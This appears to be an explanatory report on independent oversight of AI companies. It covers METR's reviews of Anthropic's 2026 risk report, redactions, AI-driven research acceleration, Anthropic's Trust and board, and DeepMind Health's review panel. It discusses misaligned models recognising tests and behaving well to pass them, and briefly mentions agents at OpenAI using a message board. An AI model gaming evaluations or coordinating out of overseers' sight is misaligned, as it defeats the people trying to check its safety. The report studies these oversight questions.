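Anthropic publishes risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how dangerous its current models are. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

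Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing about it, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

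These judgements are compatible. Imagine tests that 95% of well-behaved models pass, but that 80% of badly misaligned models pass too, because they recognise the tests and behave well. If an overseer starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is misaligned, a pass reduces it only to about 17%:

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a clean result can provide almost no evidence. An overseer might still accept the risk if the model can't do much damage.

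That reason becomes weaker as models improve. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore weak evidence about their successors. Anthropic would need better evidence of alignment or stronger safeguards for those models.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR worked only from the report and could not ask whether staff knew of other examples that were in neither version.

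METR agreed that the risk was low, but it reviewed only the report's sections on misalignment and automated research. The Next Web argues that the most serious disclosure was in another section, on chemical and biological weapons. For about eleven months, Anthropic had not applied the filters that block help with biological weapons to its contractors' chats with its models.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

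METR had much deeper access for its other project at Anthropic, which measured how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the speed-up was due to AI itself. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress could compound and leave less time to find safety problems.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what Anthropic provided. METR received internal models' test scores, forecasts for a future model, and details of how Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power each part takes. METR's staff also interviewed the people involved.

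The public part of the analysis relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a lot on how METR does the analysis. Reasonable alternatives give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies only to tasks specified well enough for a program or a language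 model to grade. Progress on messier work may be slower.

Chan and Huamani report that METR was confident that growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, a rate of 2 would then be about 1.2 without AI's help. METR also understood from Anthropic that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers there saw "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of computing power or data.

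The access seems to have changed some experts' minds. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But he adds that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who took that figure seriously could already have known some of what METR found with deep access, but METR could check the figure as an outsider.

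### When Anthropic crossed its threshold

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and the August risk report bears on whether the company had reached it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

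The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Only someone who had seen both versions could have made this criticism.

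METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, alongside the assessment of acceleration. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the assessment, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, based on her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

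On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned public share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under its policy, the threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it.

The distinction affects whether the August report was right. If the July models had already sped up research enough, Anthropic had reached the threshold and its report missed this. If the company met the threshold in November because of what it expected next, the August report could have been right when it came out. Anthropic's explanation is compatible with the second account and contains no admission of the first. The redacted evidence might help settle which is true.

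The filing came five days after METR's publications, which suggests the publications influenced it somewhat, but Anthropic had held the underlying data all along and may have been about to reach the same conclusion. METR could say publicly that the company had plausibly crossed the line, but the company's policy would take effect only if Anthropic itself declared that it had.

### Judging a redacted report

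In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is serious because details of training methods could help competitors build more powerful models sooner, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. The same details are commercially valuable to a company about to sell shares. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so a reader can't tell from the gaps which one mattered more. METR has also had security problems. In 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through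 its account, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

METR's agreements let it disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. Its statements on the three investigations of single companies differ a great deal:

- **OpenAI investigation:** apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.
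- **October review of Anthropic:** Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review of the draft.
- **November assessment of Anthropic:** most of the key evidence is missing. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of a reviewer's independence. Anthropic had the most control over the October review, which it could have vetoed, yet it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only one document, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access gives reviewers better evidence, but it also exposes more that the company will want to hide. A veto is also less visible than a redaction, because the public sees only the reviews that a company allowed to appear.

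It is more useful to check whether the unredacted evidence supports the conclusion by itself. In the November assessment, the public index supports the claim that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but it supports a doubling less firmly, given the range of 1.1 to 2.9. For the rest, readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted material. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of it. A careful reader who saw that evidence might therefore be less certain than the headline figure suggests.

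It also helps to ask whether the reviewer assessed the redactions. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, discusses the redactions and was based on an unredacted report with five passages missing from the public version. In the spring, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report had no specific redactions to comment on, but relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that readers could see only in summary. METR did not, however, review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

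Cotra has argued that a system like this is a weak basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she says that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditors simply to verify companies' claims. There are no settled methods, and it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on the tests. Unlike financial auditors, who can apply accepted rules to accounts the public never sees, AI evaluators have to make judgements that other experts might dispute, and those experts need the evidence to do so. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

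### New terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", partly in line with its pledge under the White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. It also asks that evaluators have expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet for any organisation that relies on AI companies for access.

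Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require some redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before these terms existed and expect different terms in future.

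Losing the veto matters because Anthropic can no longer completely suppress an unwelcome conclusion. Working inside the company should also help with the problem that limited the October review, since evaluators can look for examples that nobody put in a report. But Anthropic still decides whether to grant access, and METR can't order the company to act on the findings.

### Whether the findings reached a board

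METR gave private reports to the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, and METR and Redwood jointly gave one to OpenAI. The public doesn't know whether any board received the findings in full. A private report may reach only the managers or researchers who arranged the work. OpenAI promised to go over its own review with the Safety and Security Committee, but that doesn't establish that the committee read METR and Redwood's private report, which included extra quotations from the agents' reasoning.

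METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate at least some of the findings directly, in written testimony on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry. A company's directors could learn much more than the senators did, because the need to keep secrets from competitors doesn't justify keeping them from the board.

Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, would know what to ask for, because METR began as a project of his Alignment Research Center. He could request the investigators' private report and speak to them without a manager present. He would understand METR's work without help, but his history with METR means he isn't a detached judge of it.

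## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and board

Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust both rank above the managers who deal with METR. The board oversees the executives, and the Trust chooses most of the board. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares and do not approve the company's everyday decisions. The arrangement is meant to let people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's profits hold it to its purpose by choosing the right directors. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

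### Who elects the directors

The terms are in Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed two days before the listing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
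| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose | No |
| T (a single share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
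| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

According to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $17 billion to $19 billion at the prospectus's price range of $70 to $78. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing their votes. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Anthropic says in its filing that it gives the founders this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL).

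The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders' votes decide the other three. If all four Trust seats are filled, the Trust's appointees can outvote the other directors by voting together.

When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found that the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. The vacancy left three Trust appointees and three other directors. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the Trust's appointees therefore could not have outvoted management without persuading at least one other director.

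### How the arrangement can change

The Trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to their holding company for 90 days. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile investor to replace the directors quickly.

It is harder to establish how easily others can change the Trust. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Yale law professor John Morley and other lawyers who helped design the Trust explained that a supermajority of stockholders can amend it and its powers. They called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". The trustees do not have to consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, objects that the Trust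 may not be much of a check if shareholders can remove it. It also points out that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement.

Outside investors probably can't use this route alone any more, because the founders hold a majority of the general votes. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust is well protected against investors who want faster profits, but founders who sincerely believe that a dangerous model is safe could overrule it if their employees agree.

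loops could not find these important details in public in October. Under the charter at the time, nobody could convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one without the Trust's consent, so any way of dissolving the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished. A "Voting Agreement" that might restrict whom the Trust can appoint was also unpublished. loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the listing.

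### The trustees and directors

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The table shows the four trustees in office in late October, according to Lichtenberg, and the directors as of earlier that month, according to loops.

| Person | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the Trust | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities |
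| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist; chair of the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Harvard physicist; member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security |
| Dario Amodei | Director | Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder; AI researcher |
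| Daniela Amodei | Chair of the board | Anthropic's president and co-founder; Dario's sister |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director, elected by preferred shareholders before the listing | Venture capital investor |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director, chosen by the Trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director, chosen by the Trust | Former White House official under Trump |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director, chosen by the Trust | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

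Only Dario Amodei can clearly assess a technical risk report unaided, and he runs the company the report is about. Stubbs is the best placed of the others. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which required separating a faint signal from many possible errors. He also belongs to JASON, whose members are used to judging technical evidence outside their own fields. But neither he, the other trustees, nor the directors the Trust chose have made their careers in AI research.

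In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment, based partly on experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong. Trustees and directors reading the report would have to judge whether those processes are enough like real training to support conclusions about it. A good statistician could ask that question but would probably need an alignment researcher to answer it.

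Even when a company discloses a flaw in its testing, an overseer needs to recognise why it matters. Reviewing the first year of its safety framework in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason in writing first or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged the risk to be low and had disclosed the gap in its internal report, but an overseer without the right background could easily have overlooked it.

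The prospectus says the Trust's members are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other subjects. The Trust had more of that expertise at the start. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2023 forum post, the first trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Recent appointments have had other purposes. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic's announcement (2026) quoted Daniela Amodei as saying his judgement would help the company respond to AI's effects on "workforces and economies around the world". An earlier appointee, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, brought knowledge of law and international affairs but was no longer a trustee by late October. The list of members supports Mowshowitz's conclusion that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

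The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither was an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee has two. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he knows how to question a company's evidence about a product it wants to sell. That experience only partly applies to AI, because a model, unlike a drug, may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

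### What the trustees and directors are entitled to know

The Trust's oldest right to information comes from its share in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* refers to "protective provisions" that require the company to notify the Trust before certain major actions. According to loops, the actions listed in the charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice gives trustees time to ask their directors to object. But both examples concern who will own the technology, and notice of them would not alert the trustees to a failed safety test.

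Version 3.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in April 2026 and requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. It also authorises the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. These rights are significant because expert reviewers can check evidence that the trustees can't check themselves. Anthropic's summary of the change does not explain whether the company must grant a request, who pays for the review, or whether the reviewers can report to the trustees without going through management.

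This means trustees can ask for outside work, at least on risk reports. It is less clear whether they can question employees or use unreleased models. Neither the summary of the April changes nor the prospectus's outline of the Trust's powers mentions a right to do either. Trustees may well be able to do both by asking, and the trust agreement may give them rights that Anthropic has not summarised. They would learn something about unreleased models from the August risk report, which discusses how it covers them. But the trustees have no published right comparable to METR's new access to Anthropic's internal tools.

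Directors are in a stronger position, because American law normally lets them inspect a company's records. They also meet the executives regularly and can form committees. But they have to know which records to ask for, and a committee without an AI researcher is likely to struggle with that.

A planned monitoring system could give both bodies useful information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the goal of having "eyes on everything" once AI dramatically accelerates research. The company would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious conduct by employees or models. Risk reports would describe the system's status and noteworthy findings. Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration, so the plan now applies. Overseers could learn a lot from the logs, but in the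 policy's outline of the plan, Anthropic promises only the information in the reports.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer and reports from staff

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version committed the company to keeping this position and to letting staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. Reports about the officer's own conduct would go to one or more directors. This exception matters because the officer takes part in the decisions that employees may want to complain about.

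Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and describes the new governance commitments as similar to the old ones. At the same time, it issued a new internal policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation, which it published in March. The internal policy added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Informal questions could catch problems early, since an engineer who notices something odd is often unsure whether it breaks a rule. A similar option might have helped the OpenAI employees who noticed the agents' message board in May.

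However, employees can report a breach only if Anthropic has made a commitment. The current policy contains many goals that Anthropic says are not binding, and missing one of them may not count as noncompliance. Anthropic's description of the new reporting channels also doesn't mention the Trust. Unless one of those channels reaches the trustees, they learn of a breach only if the officer, an executive or a director tells them.

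### How a model gets released

Version 3.4 of the policy, which is voluntary, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible, but the change leaves the overseers without a fixed standard to hold the company to when it releases a model.

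Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model that is clearly more capable than its last one.

1. Staff test the model and assess its risks. The risk report, or an update between reports, explains whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks.
2. Management decides. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made this decision together, then shared it and the supporting evidence with the board and the Trust before going ahead.
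3. The board can intervene, because directors can instruct or dismiss the chief executive.
4. In one situation the Trust has to approve. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Trust must give their approval if the decision to proceed is partly based on marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

Anthropic lists no change to the fourth step in versions 3.1 to 3.3. This step gives the Trust a real veto over releases justified by the most worrying argument a company could make, that a model is dangerous but others will release something similar anyway. If executives instead conclude that the overall risk is low, they don't need that argument or the Trust's approval. An honest mistake about the overall risk would therefore bypass the Trust. This is a serious possibility because METR has doubts about whether the company's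 methods would reveal a higher risk.

Management decides on ordinary releases, and the board can overrule it. Trustees who object can try to persuade the directors they chose and, if that fails, replace them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. This is accurate for decisions based on marginal risk but too strong for most others.

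The board's role depends more on general corporate law than on any rule about models. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, looked in the prospectus for who has the final say over releasing a powerful and potentially dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had "seen any explicit mandate" to defer to the board. The published documents don't give Anthropic's safety and risk committee the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has in writing.

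### Can trustees oversee a company from a distance?

Anthropic says the Trust is meant to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. The design also keeps trustees at a distance from the company. Someone who worked there every day might come to share its staff's enthusiasm. By choosing directors, trustees can influence thousands of decisions they never hear about, and they don't need to understand neural networks to recognise a director who asks hard questions. Shah has run an organisation that evaluates charities, and Bernanke led a central bank that supervises other banks, so both have experience of judging institutions from outside.

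This is a good argument about appointing directors. Trustees can assess candidates without access to a model, because candidates have long public careers and the trustees can interview them and speak to former colleagues. Narasimhan's record in a heavily regulated industry, for example, was public.

Removing directors is different, because trustees need to know what the directors did after joining the board. Suppose, using invented numbers, that directors learn of 70 out of 100 serious safety problems and handle 63 of them well. The trustees would want to act on the other 37. But the directors can't warn the Trust about the 30 problems they don't know of, and they have a reason to keep quiet about the seven they handled badly. Trustees who rely on their own directors for information will therefore hear less about these 37 problems than about the 63 that were handled well.

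Aghion and Tirole's model of rubber-stamping also implies that an uninformed Trust will tend to reappoint the board. OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 had the legal right to see almost anything and still learned of important matters by accident. Anthropic's trustees are one step further from the company than those directors were.

Regular briefings only partly solve this, since they come from the company. An outside review is more promising because the reviewers don't rely on the directors or executives to interpret the evidence. Under the current policy, reaching the acceleration threshold also means that at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" outsider should review Anthropic's risk reports. The trustees have the power to approve the choice, so they can refuse a reviewer who seems too close to the company. They would still benefit from having a trustee who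 can tell a good reviewer from a merely well-known one, as Christiano could have done.

Frazier calls the choice of five people to oversee such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He adds that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Character matters a lot because the trustees have few fixed duties and can decide how much to investigate. But even an honest trustee has no reason to act after hearing only good news, so the gamble also depends on what the trustees find out.

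There is little public evidence of how the trustees use their powers. They contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's annual public benefit report (2026), but the rest is the company's assessment of itself. The empty board seat is more informative, and it counts against the Trust. The Trust's main power is choosing directors, which requires no access to the company's systems. Yet it left one of its four seats vacant for months while Anthropic prepared to go public and published a risk report that raised the company's estimate of the danger from misalignment. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, or waiting until the new structure was settled.

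Trustees may also have little experience in the role. When Anthropic listed, Bernanke had been a trustee for about five months and Stubbs for about one. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or choose the Trust's directors, so the pressure is more likely to reach the trustees indirectly, through executives and employees whose wealth now depends on the share price.

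## Advisory panels at Google and Meta

Google and Meta have tried panels of outsiders. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who can elect directors, these panels have no say in who runs the company. Reviewers at DeepMind Health, a Google-owned unit, could examine almost anything there and publish what they liked. Google's 2019 advisory council ended before its first meeting. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, but only on individual posts.

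### Nine reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, founded a health unit in February 2016. Its first product, Streams, was a phone app that alerted hospital staff to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function with few early symptoms. Streams used a standard National Health Service formula and no AI, but to test it, DeepMind had received identifiable records of 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free, a London hospital group. The unit expected people to worry about a Google company holding medical records, and it recruited nine unpaid Independent Reviewers to monitor its work.

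Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, picked the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel himself. He had known none of them before, and he wrote in the panel's first annual report (2017) that the company needed people "to yell at us". None of the nine was a machine learning researcher. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The others included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*; Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist; and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist.

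The reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that his lawyers "took a little more convincing". They could speak to the press at any time and hire any experts. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, and agreed to raise the amount after they spent £59,315 in the first year. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that they could see any information except confidential patient data and that DeepMind had no say in what they wrote. METR has less freedom today, because companies can usually redact its reports. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies with sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

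### Buying in expertise

The panel wrote that it could not itself assess the security of DeepMind's software, so it invited three firms to quote and hired First Base Technologies. The firm's analysts spent two weeks examining the app, its connections to other systems, the servers and the way DeepMind wrote its code, and they went inside the data centre. They found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity. One of the low-severity weaknesses was that the app did not make staff log in regularly, which a sophisticated attacker might exploit. The reviewers thought the infrequent logins might be a reasonable trade-off in an emergency.

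They published First Base's reports in full. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit, and it replied that it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

The panel was less rigorous about following up. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that the unit had "now dealt with these issues" and that the panel saw no need for another audit. But in its reply, printed just above, the unit described several fixes as planned and one as held up by other people's software. DeepMind argued that its design already guarded against the problems. That may well be true, but the reviewers seem to have accepted the claim without checking it.

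They also hired clinical specialists, found through the medical royal colleges, and a consultancy to study how staff would use the app. The specialists liked the technology but thought DeepMind had sometimes underestimated how hard it would be to introduce in a hospital. The consultancy found that clinicians could not use their screens while wearing surgical gloves. All this cost far less than even a basic review of a frontier AI company would, though a kidney app is a much smaller thing to review.

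A general understanding of the technology was harder to get from hired experts. Quartz reported from the press briefing on the first report that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. This did little harm for Streams, which contained no AI, but the unit was also training models to read eye scans and plan radiotherapy. A hired expert can answer questions about such models only if someone on the panel knows to ask them.

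### Could the panel have stopped the Royal Free transfer?

The Royal Free sent DeepMind the patient records in October and November 2015. On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had failed to comply with the law when it sent them. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had not adequately informed patients that it would use their data in a test. The ICO asked the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. Quartz described the ruling as a finding that DeepMind had handled the data unlawfully, but the ICO ruled against the hospital.

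The panel could not have prevented the transfer, because it did not exist in 2015. Its first report says DeepMind announced the panel together with the health unit, which would mean February 2016, but the Science Media Centre says DeepMind approached the members in June. In response to the ruling, DeepMind (2017) claimed that it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". *New Scientist* had criticised the data agreement in April 2016, so the claim can't be right if the invitations went out in June.

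It is unclear whether a panel with the same rights would have stopped the transfer, had one existed. DeepMind had no duty to consult its reviewers before acting, so they might not have heard about the plan in time, and they had no power to veto it. They could have gone to the press, though, and the company was so worried about its reputation that it might have backed down. DeepMind admitted in 2017 that it had been a mistake not to publicise the work when it began.

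The reviewers' later handling of the matter gives some reason for doubt. They commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve, who had access to unredacted documents. He advised that DeepMind had acted only as a "data processor", an organisation that handles data on another's instructions. The hospital was the "data controller" and so was legally responsible for how the test used patients' data. The reviewers concluded that any breach was a matter for the hospital and said they would not comment further. They had no role in reviewing the hospital and had not spoken to it about the matter.

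They were probably right about the law, since they later reported that the regulator had also treated DeepMind as a processor. But a panel that understood its job this way in 2015 would have checked whether DeepMind was following the hospital's instructions, found that it was, and had no reason to object.

The reviewers also called for a way of testing software "without compromising confidential patient information". medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, replied that such methods already existed and that DeepMind "just didn't use any of them". It linked to a test environment that the Royal Free already had for its records software. If medConfidential is right, the panel needed expertise in hospital software much more than it needed wider access. An expert could have asked at the first meeting why an app still in testing needed 1.6 million real records. DeepMind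 later built a set of simulated patients for testing, and the panel commended it for this.

In November 2016, DeepMind and the hospital replaced their original agreement with a much better one. The panel was in place by then, but in its report it attributed the change to criticism in *New Scientist* and other media.

### The question about Alphabet

In June 2018 the panel published 12 principles for health technology companies, on matters such as privacy, reasonable profit and staff's freedom to raise concerns. DeepMind Health agreed to let the panel judge it against these principles every year. This would have given the panel a fixed standard, which the overseers of frontier AI companies often lack.

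In the same report, the reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told the unit to break a promise, or if a new chief executive abandoned promises that went beyond the law. The unit's website, for instance, said that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers did not object to the cloud's security, but they wanted DeepMind to explain what the promise meant and to find ways to ensure that such promises would hold despite a change of leadership or an order from Alphabet.

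DeepMind and the panel had also revised the panel's terms. Reviewers would receive £6,157 a year, because the workload had become too heavy for volunteers. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. The reviewers also agreed to give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Requiring notice is much less restrictive than a veto, and it gives a company a chance to correct mistakes. DeepMind's power over appointments was the more serious weakness, because a company that chooses its reviewers can avoid criticism without censoring them.

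It never became clear how these terms would work. On 13 November 2018, five months after the report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) called this "a major milestone". Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. Huppert writes that DeepMind's core business took back the unit's research, Google Health took the rest, and neither has used an equivalent panel since.

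The reviewers had seen the danger to the unit's independence but could do nothing about it, because their rights came from the unit itself. Their freedom to publish may also have kept them from learning of the plan. Huppert says they had a right to be told what was going on in DeepMind Health, but not about Alphabet-level matters that required a non-disclosure agreement. METR, by contrast, has accepted redactions at Anthropic in return for deeper access.

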